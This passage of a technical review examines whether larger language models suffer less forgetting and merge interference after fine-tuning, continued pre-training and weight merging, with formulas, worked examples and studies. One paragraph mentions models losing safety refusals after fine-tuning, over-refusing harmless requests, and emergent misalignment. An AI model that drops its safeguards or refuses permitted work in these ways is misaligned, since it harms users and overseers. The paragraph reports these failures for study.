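# Are larger language models more robust than smaller ones to damage from fine-tuning, continued pre-training and weight merging?

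## What later training and merging do to a model, and what can go wrong

Fine-tuning, continued pre-training and weight merging change a large language model after its initial training. Each can give the model new skills, but can also damage skills it already had. For example, a model trained further on legal documents may become worse at arithmetic, or stop answering in the format its users rely on. Researchers disagree about whether larger models are damaged less by such changes. This matters because many organisations adapt models that someone else built, and developers often test a training recipe on a small model before paying to run it on a large one. Those tests overstate the damage to the large model if damage shrinks with size. Otherwise, choosing a larger model gives no extra protection.

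### Pre-training

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers in this calculation that training can adjust are called parameters, or weights. A model's size is the number of parameters it has, so a "7B" model has seven billion.

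Pre-training is the first, long training on a large, general body of text. For each passage, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. The learning rate sets how far each shift goes. The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | all tokens before xₜ)

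Here T is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one, its loss is zero; at one half the loss is 0.69 nats, and at one quarter it is 1.39. Small differences matter, because a rise of 0.1 nats in the loss on some text means the model gives the correct tokens about 10 per cent less probability than before, by geometric mean.

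*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step in the making of two open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then trained on another 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering, followed by 50 or 100 billion more to accustom them to long documents. The last stages turned them into assistants that follow instructions and turn down harmful requests. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts those last stages at about 45 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the pre-training text.

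The two Olmo models also differ in how much pre-training text they were trained on relative to their size. The smaller one was trained on roughly 850 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 170 for the larger one after about 5.5 trillion tokens. The larger model may therefore have more spare capacity, meaning room to store new information without overwriting old information. This ratio often differs between small and large models from the same family, so comparing them often doesn't isolate the effect of size.

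### Training after pre-training

Post-training is any training that comes after pre-training, and the base model of a post-training run is the model it starts from. The most common kind of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and narrower dataset. Fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses produces an instruction-tuned model, which does what a user asks, whereas a model that has only been pre-trained would just continue the user's text.

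Full fine-tuning may change every weight. That is expensive for a large model, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the model has a weight matrix W₀, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + BA

in which B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 8 hold about 65,000 between them. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins, and afterwards a developer can add BA into W₀ and obtain an ordinary set of weights. Subtracting BA restores the original exactly. Freezing W₀ does not in itself protect old skills, though, because as long as the addition is in place it acts on every input, including inputs that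 have nothing to do with the new task.

Continued pre-training keeps the next-token objective and applies it to a large body of new text, usually from one domain or language. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) describes LLaMat, a materials science model that was trained this way on about 30 billion tokens of materials text and crystallographic data before instruction tuning. Continued pre-training differs from fine-tuning in degree, but the difference is large. Fine-tuning typically changes a weight by no more than about 0.002, according to measurements in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), whereas continued pre-training can quickly produce changes of around 0.03.

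Preference training works from comparisons. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the classic version, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays out, developers first train a separate reward model to give each answer a score r, on the assumption that

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model using those scores. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises the effect as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of disfavoured ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same effect by training on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Developers rely on preference training to shape much of a model's manner with users, including when it refuses requests.

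### Merging

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, without further training. These models are usually experts, which are copies of one base model that have each been fine-tuned on a different task or domain. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) explain in *Arcee's MergeKit*, which describes a widely used merging toolkit, that the standard methods require models with the same architecture and the same starting weights. The starting weights matter because a network's internal units can be reordered without changing what the network computes. Two models trained separately may therefore have the same feature in different positions, and averaging their weights position by position then mixes unrelated features. Experts fine-tuned from the same base avoid this problem because they inherit its arrangement of features.

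Write θ₀ for the weights of the base model and θ₁ to θₙ for those of the n experts. Plain averaging, which *Model soups* (2022) applied to fine-tuned versions of a single model, is

θₘ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Task arithmetic works with the changes that fine-tuning made. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as an expert's weights minus the weights of its base, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, and add the task vectors together:

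θₘ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

The scaling factor λ is a single number chosen by testing candidate values on held-out data. When λ = 1/n, the formula is the same as plain averaging. Larger values keep more of what each expert learned and move the merged model further from the base model.

TIES ("trim, elect sign and merge") is meant to keep task vectors from interfering with one another. In *TIES-Merging* (2023), Yadav, Tam and colleagues describe three steps. The trim step keeps the largest changes in each task vector (the top 20 per cent by default) and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, the elect step adds up the surviving changes across all experts and takes the sign of the total, so one expert's change of −0.5 outweighs two experts' changes of +0.1 each. The merge step averages only the surviving changes with that sign, multiplies the average by λ and adds the result to the base.

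DARE ("drop and rescale"), the method of Yu and colleagues, thins the task vectors at random. Each change becomes zero with probability p, and each survivor grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p):

new change = 0 with probability p, or old change / (1 − p) otherwise

DARE preserves the expected value of every change, and so the expected output of any single layer that multiplies its input by the weights. It prepares models for merging, which a developer then does with task arithmetic or TIES. It is useful for merging because it makes collisions rare. At p = 0.9, two experts that changed the same weight will both keep their change only one time in a hundred. DARE depends on the changes being small, and Yu and colleagues find that it doesn't work on changes as large as those from continued pre-training.

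SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) joins two models along an arc. A straight line between two points on a sphere cuts through the inside, so a plain average of two weight vectors is usually shorter than the vectors themselves. To avoid the shrinkage, SLERP uses

θₘ = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

where Ω is the angle between the two vectors and α runs from 0 (all of one model) to 1 (all of the other). When the vectors point in almost the same direction, implementations such as the one in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) fall back on the straight line. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) describes a variant that interpolates between task vectors instead of whole models, which matters more than it may seem, because two experts from one base can be nearly parallel as models while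 their task vectors point in quite different directions.

### A merge with three weights

Suppose a model has only three weights, with base values of 1.00, 2.00 and −1.00. Fine-tuning on task A changes them by +0.50, +0.30 and −0.02. Fine-tuning on task B changes them by −0.40, +0.02 and +0.20. Both tasks change the first weight the most, but in opposite directions.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
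|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Expert A | 1.50 | 2.30 | −1.02 |
| Expert B | 0.60 | 2.02 | −0.80 |
| Plain averaging | 1.05 | 2.16 | −0.91 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 1.10 | 2.32 | −0.82 |
| TIES, two largest changes kept, λ = 1 | 1.50 | 2.30 | −0.80 |
| SLERP between whole models, α = 0.5 | 1.06 | 2.18 | −0.92 |

Plain averaging leaves the first weight at 1.05, close to its starting value, because the +0.50 and −0.40 changes nearly cancel. Neither task gets the change it needed. The other two weights have a milder problem, dilution. Only expert A changed the second weight substantially, and averaging that change with B's negligible +0.02 cuts it nearly in half. Task arithmetic at λ = 1 fixes the dilution but not the cancellation.

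TIES restores the second and third weights in full because it trims the negligible changes before averaging. On the first weight, A wins the vote because its change is larger, so TIES discards B's change. This helps task A but leaves task B worse off than no change at all, since task B needs a weight of 0.60 and the merged weight is 1.50. SLERP lands within a few hundredths of the plain average because the two experts, taken as whole models, are only about 15 degrees apart, and at so small an angle an arc almost coincides with a straight line. The table omits DARE because its outcome would depend on a few coin tosses. DARE makes sense only with a great many weights, where the random errors tend to average out.

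In a real model no one can read off which weights a task "needs", but distance gives a rough guide to the danger. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound for the average of two experts:

L(average of θ₁ and θ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

L is the loss, K measures how sharply the loss can curve, and the last term is the squared distance between the experts. Doubling the distance quadruples the worst case. The actual loss may fall far below this upper bound, but the bound explains why experts that have stayed near their common base are safer to merge than those that have moved far from it.

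### The kinds of damage

Forgetting means that a model loses, during later training, an ability it had before. Ordinary training can cause this because it minimizes the loss only on the new text, so nothing prevents a change that helps with contracts or crystal structures from also damaging the model's French grammar. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old text, or text the model itself generated, into the new training data. But as *A Deafening Silence* (2026) points out, the original data is often unavailable to whoever does the later training.

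Interference is the loss of performance that occurs when the task vectors in a merge conflict, as on the first weight above. It is separate from forgetting, since two experts may each have kept every old skill and still produce a poor merge. A merged model can have both problems if the experts had forgotten something before the merge.

Researchers long measured forgetting as a fall in factual knowledge or test accuracy. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as systematic drift from the base model that harms the model's capabilities, its default behaviour or how reliably it carries out instructions. By that definition, a model can forget even if its test scores don't fall. For example, it may give the right answer but no longer in the structured format that software expects, or it may lose track of a commitment it made two turns earlier. Some drift is a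 matter of taste, and some users may prefer shorter answers, for example, even if others find them annoying.

When a model loses its ability to follow instructions, the failure can be obvious. During the work behind *Atomistic Language Models Understand and Generate Materials* (2026), a model trained with LoRA for materials science began to output links to an image-hosting site or repeat itself without stopping. Such a model may still have its knowledge of chemistry, but for a user the effect is much the same as if it had lost it.

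Loss of safety behaviour is the failure with the widest consequences. A model that used to decline a request for help with a weapon may comply after fine-tuning, even when the new data contained nothing harmful. A model that starts refusing ordinary requests is also damaged, so Thede and colleagues test models on harmless prompts as well as unsafe ones. A more alarming variant is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow dataset leads to harmful behaviour across many unrelated topics.

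### What "more robust" could mean

A larger model can be more robust than a smaller one in three senses. It may have a smaller absolute drop, meaning that it loses fewer points on an old test (or gains fewer nats of loss on old text) after the same treatment. It may have a smaller proportional drop, meaning that it loses a smaller share of the ability it started with. Or it may have a better trade-off curve, which shows the most old ability a model can keep at each level of gain on the new task. The same two models can rank differently depending on which measure a researcher uses.

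There are three views on whether larger models are more robust. The first is that they are, both because they forget less in later training and because, as Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, they are easier to merge. The second is that size alone gives no protection. Results from Thede and colleagues support this view, since they show no consistent dependence on size. The third is that the protection is sometimes real but comes mainly from things that tend to change along with size, above all the spare capacity left after pre-training and the learning rate of the later training.

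## The view that larger models forget less

The idea that larger models forget less comes mainly from research on image classifiers. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found that when networks of several sizes were trained on one task after another, the larger ones lost less of what they had learned first. Other researchers have since reported the same pattern in language models, and one group has fitted a formula that predicts how much a model of a given size will forget.

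### Image classifiers

Pre-training taught these networks to label about 14 million photographs. The main test split CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, into two tasks. Each network first learned to tell apart aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, then trained only on dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The smallest vision transformer (an image model with much the same architecture as a language model) had 5.7 million parameters and lost about 6.5 per cent accuracy on the first five classes. The largest had 86.7 million and lost less than half a per cent. In earlier work on the same kind of split, a ResNet, an older type of image network, lost close to 40 per cent, and still lost 5 per cent when it replayed old pictures.

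A network can keep its old skills by learning little of the new task. To rule this out, Ramasesh and colleagues repeated the second stage at several learning rates and recorded accuracy on both tasks as training went on. For the same accuracy on the new task, larger networks kept more of their accuracy on the old one. The pattern also held for other pairs of tasks, which involved pets, flowers, birds, cars, house numbers and clip art. Size helped even with house numbers and clip art, which look little like the photographs used in pre-training. In a longer test with ten tasks in a row, the largest transformer lost 1.8 per cent per task on average.

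Without pre-training, ResNets forgot much more, and the large ones forgot about as much as the small ones. Pre-trained networks are usually better at the first task too, which could have explained the difference, but they still forgot less when the researchers cut their first-task training short to match the accuracies. Longer pre-training and more pre-training data reduced forgetting further. Some evidence suggests that size can help even without pre-training. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a large robot-control model trained from scratch hardly forgot anything, while smaller versions forgot more, but the researchers describe that comparison as an initial investigation.

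People who fine-tune a language model usually care more about what the model learned in pre-training than about the previous fine-tuning task. In an appendix, Ramasesh and colleagues tested the equivalent for images by checking how well fine-tuned networks could still do the original labelling task. The results were much worse than for the previous fine-tuning task.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After CIFAR-10 | After house numbers |
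|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest transformer | 5.7M | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Middle transformer | 19.6M | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| Largest transformer | 86.7M | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| Smallest ResNet | 14.0M | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Largest ResNet | 62.6M | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

Larger transformers clearly forgot less. After training on house numbers, the smallest had lost 97 per cent of its original accuracy and the largest 37 per cent. The ResNets lost nearly all their original accuracy at both sizes, and the larger one lost more percentage points because it started with higher accuracy. So even where size reduces forgetting on a sequence of small tasks, it may not preserve the broad abilities from pre-training.

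### Why orthogonal representations would limit forgetting

Ramasesh and colleagues looked for a cause in the networks' representations. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input just before its final layer. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is zero.

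Suppose the final layer gives an input x the score s(x) = w · f(x), where f(x) is the representation and w is a list of weights. A training step on a new example b adds a multiple of b's representation to the weights, so w becomes w + c f(b). The number c depends on the learning rate and on how wrong the score was. The score of an old example a then changes by

s_new(a) − s_old(a) = c × f(a) · f(b)

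If the two representations are orthogonal, the right-hand side is zero and the old example's score does not change. For instance, if f(a) = (1, 0) and f(b) = (0, 1), training on b has no effect on a. If f(b) = (0.8, 0.6), a's score moves 80 per cent as far as b's, whether or not that improves the prediction for a.

To measure how far two classes of pictures are from being orthogonal, the researchers used a quantity called trace overlap:

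overlap = Σ (f(a) · f(b))² / √[Σ (f(a) · f(a′))² × Σ (f(b) · f(b′))²]

The numerator sums over every pair with one picture from each class. The sums in the denominator run over pairs within a single class, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. An overlap of 0 means every picture in one class is orthogonal to every picture in the other. The average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 for a mid-sized ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 for a pre-trained one. Among pre-trained networks, the overlap fell as size increased. It showed no clear decline among ResNets trained from scratch, which matches the finding that size didn't help them.

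This match is suggestive, but Ramasesh and colleagues offer it only as a partial explanation. The argument above covers only the final layer, but fine-tuning changes every layer and so changes the representations themselves. Earlier experiments in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found the most forgetting at intermediate overlap, so a network whose overlap falls from very high to moderate could in principle forget more.

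### Width and depth

A similar argument applies to all of a network's weights at once. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers that describes how the loss would change if each weight were nudged upwards. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the new task's loss, L₂. After one small step with learning rate η, the old task's loss L₁ changes by approximately

change in L₁ ≈ −η × (gradient of L₁) · (gradient of L₂)

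A training step on the new task helps the old task if the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions, harms it if they point in opposing directions, and has almost no effect if they are orthogonal. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, found that the gradients of successive tasks were closer to orthogonal in wider networks, meaning those with more units in each layer. They found two other differences that should reduce forgetting. In wider networks, a new task produced large gradients for a smaller share of the weights, and the weights ended up closer, relative to their size, to where they had been after the first task.

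Wider networks forgot less. In one experiment, two-layer networks learned to read handwritten digits, then the same digits rotated by increasing angles. After five tasks, a network with 32 units per layer had lost 62 per cent on the first task, compared with 48 per cent for a network with 2,048. On 20 small photograph tasks, making a network eight times as wide reduced forgetting of the first task from 42 to 31 per cent. The wider networks also learned each new task slightly better, so their better retention didn't come from learning less.

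Adding layers didn't reduce forgetting, and in some cases it made forgetting worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared a wide network with 10 layers to a narrower one with 28 layers and nearly the same number of parameters (about 3.7 million and 3.6 million). Average forgetting was 29.4 per cent in the 10-layer network and 36.2 per cent in the 28-layer one. They explain that deeper networks had larger gradients in the early layers, so training on a new task changed those layers' weights more.

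This may also explain an apparent conflict with Ramasesh and colleagues, who found that size gave no benefit to ResNets trained from scratch. Their larger ResNets had more layers but weren't wider. But *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that width had almost no effect in networks trained until they made no mistakes on their training pictures, and *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that extra width prevented forgetting only in networks whose training stopped before they reached high accuracy on each task. Developers of language models usually increase width and depth together, so the number of parameters is at best a rough guide to any protection from width.

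### From images to language

Ramasesh and colleagues included one preliminary experiment on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters. The models trained on film reviews for 1,500 steps and then on English Wikipedia for 10,000. Larger models reached a higher best combined accuracy at predicting the next token in the two kinds of text. This is weak evidence that they forget less, because larger models predict most text better to begin with, so their combined accuracy could be higher even if they forgot just as much as smaller ones.

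Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, measured forgetting more directly in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They paused a model's training, trained it once on a batch of text it hadn't seen, and then returned to the usual data. The share of tokens in that batch that the model predicted correctly fell quickly at first and then levelled off, at a higher value in larger models.

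But this experiment doesn't change the kind of text the model trains on, and that change is what makes fine-tuning dangerous. The special batch came from the same source as the rest of the training data, so the later training kept exercising the same general skills. The measure also counts a token as remembered whenever the model's top guess is right, so a larger model would score higher even if it had never seen the batch.

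### A scaling law for forgetting

The most precise evidence for this view comes from a group at Apple. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained five language models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on general web text. Each received about 100 tokens of pre-training text per parameter, so the comparison largely avoids the imbalance between the two Olmo models. (The ratio did fall somewhat, from about 124 for the smallest model to 79 for the largest.)

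The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers from arXiv, computer code, emails and parliamentary debates. They used between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new text, and mixed in between 0 and 5 per cent of the original pre-training text as replay. That made 1,500 fine-tuning runs. In each run, they took the model at the point where its loss on unseen text from the new domain was lowest, and measured how far its loss on general text had risen. One formula fitted the results well:

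L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|
| L | Loss on general pre-training text after fine-tuning | |
| L₀ | The same loss before fine-tuning | |
| N | Number of parameters in the model | |
| D | Number of different tokens of new text available for fine-tuning | |
| p | Share of the fine-tuning mix that is replayed pre-training text, from 0 to 1 | |
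| α | How steeply forgetting falls as the model gets larger | 0.74 |
| β | How steeply forgetting rises with more new text | 0.30 |
| A | Overall amount of forgetting that the new domain causes | 1523 |
| B | How effective replay is | 544 |
| E | A rise in loss that is the same for every model size | 0.06 |

The amount of new text is in the numerator because with more of it, a model can train longer before overfitting, and the longer training moves it further from the base model. Model size is in the denominator, so larger models forget less. The formula gives L in nats.

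Take 3 million tokens of arXiv papers and no replay, so that p = 0. The part of the formula that depends on size is

41 million parameters: 1523 × 3,000,000^0.30 / 41,000,000^0.74 ≈ 0.31 nats

1.27 billion parameters: 1523 × 3,000,000^0.30 / 1,270,000,000^0.74 ≈ 0.02 nats

N and D must be raw counts, as they are here. Entering them in millions, as 41 and 3, would give an implausibly large rise of about 136 nats. A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of only 10.4 nats.

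The larger model is 31 times the size of the smaller one, and its size-dependent forgetting is about one-thirteenth as large. The gap in total forgetting is narrower because the constant E is added for both models. With E included, the loss rises by about 0.37 nats in the small model and 0.08 in the large one. This means the small model assigns about 31 per cent less probability than before to the correct tokens in general text, and the large model about 8 per cent less.

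E is nonzero because fine-tuning undoes some of the improvement from the end of pre-training. In that final stretch, the learning rate falls to a very low value, which lowers the model's loss. Fine-tuning then starts at a higher, constant rate, which raises the loss again. According to Bethune and colleagues, the loss would rise even if the model were fine-tuned on more text like its pre-training data.

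With the exponents for arXiv papers, doubling the model's size cuts the size-dependent term by 40 per cent, and training on ten times as much new text doubles it. A model about 2.5 times larger can therefore train on ten times as much new text with the same amount of forgetting. Replay takes far less compute than enlarging the model. At 1 per cent replay (p = 0.01), 1 + Bp = 1 + 5.44 = 6.44, which has the same effect in the formula as multiplying N by about 6.4. For the 41-million-parameter model, the size-dependent term falls from 0.31 to about 0.08 nats, the level the formula gives for a model of 264 million parameters without replay.

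The advantage of size varies between domains. With 3 million tokens of mathematics exercises, the formula gives size-dependent forgetting of about 0.64 nats for the smallest model and 0.05 for the largest. For ordinary web pages, which resemble the pre-training text, the figures are about 0.08 and 0.03. In these two cases, size helps more where the smallest model forgets more. Bethune and colleagues suggest that a small model has to divide its capacity between old and new text, whereas a large one has room for both. If so, the underlying cause would be spare capacity rather than size itself.

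The comparison between sizes is confounded by learning rate. The researchers set each model's fine-tuning rate at one thirtieth of its peak rate in pre-training, and that peak was lower for the two largest models (0.0003) than for the other three (0.001). The larger models were therefore fine-tuned at less than a third of the smaller models' rate, which would reduce forgetting at any size. As a check, the researchers fitted the formula using only the three smaller models, which all had the same learning rate, and it predicted the loss of the two larger ones on general text with an average error of 0.83 per cent. This is some reassurance, but for a model with a loss of 3 nats the error is about 0.025 nats, roughly as large as the whole size-dependent term for the largest model in the arXiv example. The check therefore can't show how much of the large models' advantage came from their lower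 fine-tuning rate.

### Translation, and what heavy fine-tuning does

Translation is a more practical test, because a model that can translate between many languages may lose some of them when it trains on a few. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned models on some languages and measured translation quality on language combinations that weren't in the new data. Among instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the 7-billion-parameter model forgot substantially less than the 0.5-billion-parameter one. Of two older models built only for translation, the one with 0.6 billion parameters forgot less than the one with 0.2 billion.

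The amount of new data also mattered a great deal. With 117,000 sentence pairs, most models forgot little. With 54 million, all of them forgot more, and the models built only for translation collapsed on some combinations. The two datasets covered different languages and differed in quality, so Liu and Niehues also took samples of increasing size from the larger one. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, quality hardly changed. With 120,000 it began to fall, and with 1.2 million the forgetting was severe. Fine-tuning on more data can therefore remove the protection that a larger model provides. Liu and Niehues conclude that forgetting depends on the size of the model relative to the amount of new data, as it does in the formula for arXiv papers.

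Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, was the largest model in the study, but its size didn't prevent it from forgetting badly, even on the small dataset. When translating between two languages that the new data had paired only with English, it produced the right language 22 per cent of the time, down from 85 per cent. Much of the ability was still there, however. After fine-tuning with instructions written in the target language instead of English, the model chose the right language 82 per cent of the time and translated better than before any fine-tuning.

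Learning rate complicates this study too. Full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was unstable at the rate used for the small one, so Liu and Niehues used a fifth of that rate. The 7-billion-parameter model forgot roughly as much when they trained it with LoRA, for which they report no such reduction. This is some evidence that learning rate isn't the whole explanation, but LoRA changes the weights differently, so the same rate doesn't have the same effect as in full fine-tuning.

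### Small models and indirect measures

Most of the careful evidence for this view comes from models that are very small by current standards. The largest image network that Ramasesh and colleagues tested had 87 million parameters, and the largest language model behind the scaling law had 1.27 billion. Developers now routinely fine-tune models many times larger. If the arXiv formula did hold at those sizes, increasing model size further would give very little extra protection, at least for a short fine-tuning run. For the same 3 million tokens, the size-dependent term would be about 0.007 nats at 7 billion parameters and 0.001 at 70 billion, both far below the constant rise of 0.06.

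Loss on general text is also an indirect measure of what users care about. It averages over every token, so a small rise could mean that the model predicts slightly worse everywhere or that it has completely lost one rare skill. Tirumala and colleagues found that the loss on their special batch could keep rising even after the share of correctly predicted tokens had levelled off. Loss on general text can also miss the changes in behaviour that Thede and colleagues count as forgetting.

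Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, provide some of the missing evidence on behaviour. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions before and after further training, counted the questions that went from right to wrong, and subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. They covered nearly 30 combinations of model and training, mostly with publicly released models of up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models forgot less after instruction tuning, and slightly less after continued pre-training on code and after brief training on worked examples of reasoning. Even slightly less forgetting is meaningful, because larger models usually start with more correct answers to lose.

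Harmon and colleagues found a less clear pattern after reasoning training on large datasets, where no single factor, including size, explained the results. Models trained on a broad mix of subjects forgot less than those trained only on code, and some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to answer in the required format. The models came from different developers and also differed in their data and training methods, so it is hard to isolate the effect of size.

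## The view that larger models merge better

The other half of the case for larger models concerns merging, where the main danger is that experts interfere with each other. Most of the evidence comes from two large sets of experiments, one on Google's PaLM-2 models and one on the openly released Qwen2.5 family. Larger merged models did better than smaller ones in both, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to lower interference and how much to the larger models being better before merging.

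### Merging PaLM-2 models

Earlier studies had mostly merged a few small models. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav and colleagues used PaLM-2 models with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters. At each size, they used one base model that was only pre-trained and one that was also instruction-tuned. They fully fine-tuned experts on different tasks, then made 384 merges of two to eight experts each, using plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, or DARE combined with TIES.

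On the experts' own tasks, they divided each merged model's score by that of the expert for the task, so 1 means the merge lost nothing. On tasks that none of the experts had trained on, they divided the merged model's score by the base model's, so anything above 1 is an improvement.

Larger models scored higher after merging, and more experts could be merged before scores fell far. Instruction tuning had a similar effect. When the number of experts rose from two to eight, the relative score of the pre-trained 8-billion-parameter model on the experts' own tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.39, while that of the instruction-tuned model of the same size fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Merging also improved performance on unseen tasks, where merges of eight large experts often did better than a single model trained on all eight tasks together.

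The four merging methods gave very similar results at 64 billion parameters. Yadav and colleagues suggest that models this large have many more parameters than the tasks require, so even simple averaging works well. The similar results are indirect evidence of lower interference, because if TIES no longer beats simple averaging, there may be few conflicts between task vectors left for it to resolve.

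The researchers made all these experts themselves under controlled conditions. Merging is less reliable with publicly released experts. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit et al., 2026) found that, with such experts, several methods designed to reduce interference typically brought no notable improvement over the base model.

### Size and the quality of the base model

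In merges of eight experts, instruction tuning more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's relative score without adding parameters. Larger models are usually better at most tasks before fine-tuning, so size may help merging mainly by providing a better base.

Part of this benefit could come from how merged models are scored. Suppose an expert scores 80 on its task, and merging removes half of the gain from fine-tuning. If the base model scored 40, the merged model scores 60, for a relative score of 0.75. If the base model scored 70, the merged model scores 75, for a relative score of 0.94. The model with the better base looks more robust, even though merging removed the same share of the gain.

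The wording of the claim has also changed. The 2024 preprint concluded that larger models make merging easier, but the version published in 2025 concludes only that they perform better when merged. The second claim is easier to defend because it would be true even if merging damaged models of every size equally.

A better base model can also help in a way that the scoring doesn't explain. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied which experts survive merging when all of them are trained from the same model, so that size is held constant. They gave Llama-3.2-3B multiple-choice questions about facts and, for each one it got wrong, trained a separate LoRA on a relevant Wikipedia page. This corrected the answer in 639 cases. They then merged each of these LoRAs with random selections of the others and recorded how often the answer stayed correct.

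Correct answers survived merging more often when the base model had given the correct option nearly as much probability as the one it chose. The size of the weight changes had almost no correlation with survival (about 0.1). The base model had failed all of these questions, so a merged model couldn't get them right just by reverting to the base model's answer. In a second experiment, on 81 tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, experts also lost less performance where the base model was already good at the task.

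Rahamim and colleagues think that how well an expert survives merging depends mostly on the expert itself. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) argues that it also depends on the partner model and the merging method. Either way, if larger models know more to begin with, their experts should merge better for that reason alone. Choosing a larger model would still help, but so would choosing a small model with unusually good pre-training.

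*CABS+* (2026), a study of merging methods, offers more recent support for the view but has the same problem. Simple merges scored 1.06 per cent below the separate experts at 7 billion parameters, 0.06 per cent below at 13 billion, and 1.28 per cent above at 70 billion. The proposed explanation is that larger models have room to store knowledge of different tasks in separate parts of their weights. But the experts' average score also rose with size, from 85.1 to 90.2, so the improvement in merging could come from either the extra room or a better base model. The choice of tasks mattered far more than size. A merge of two experts on similar paraphrase tasks scored 0.73 per cent above the separate experts, while a merge of an instruction-following expert with a mathematics expert scored 14 per cent below.

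### A scaling law for merging

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, evaluated 10,866 merged models, most of them built from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At each size they trained nine expert models, covering five fields of mathematics, three sciences and code. They used the same learning rate at every size, which avoids one of the confounders in the scaling law for forgetting.

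For each number of experts from one to nine, they merged every possible combination, or a random sample of combinations for the larger models. They then averaged the loss on unseen text over all these combinations. One formula fitted the averages closely:

L = L* + B × N^(−β) + A₀ × N^(−γ) / (k + b)

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters and k is the number of experts merged. The first two terms make up the floor, which is the loss that merges would approach if k could grow without limit. The last term is the tail, the extra loss from merging only k experts. The constant b is a small correction, and β and γ set how fast the floor and the tail shrink as models get larger. (These symbols are unrelated to the ones in the formula for forgetting.)

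A short argument explains the shape of the tail. Treat the experts' task vectors as random draws with mean μ. A plain average of k of them equals μ plus an error ε, and the variance of this error is 1/k times that of a single task vector. For small errors, the loss of the merged model is approximately

L(θ₀ + μ + ε) ≈ L(θ₀ + μ) + g · ε + ½ εᵀHε

where g is the gradient of the loss at θ₀ + μ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Averaged over many combinations of experts, the middle term vanishes because the errors have mean zero. The last term remains, because where the loss curves upwards, an error in either direction raises it. The result is

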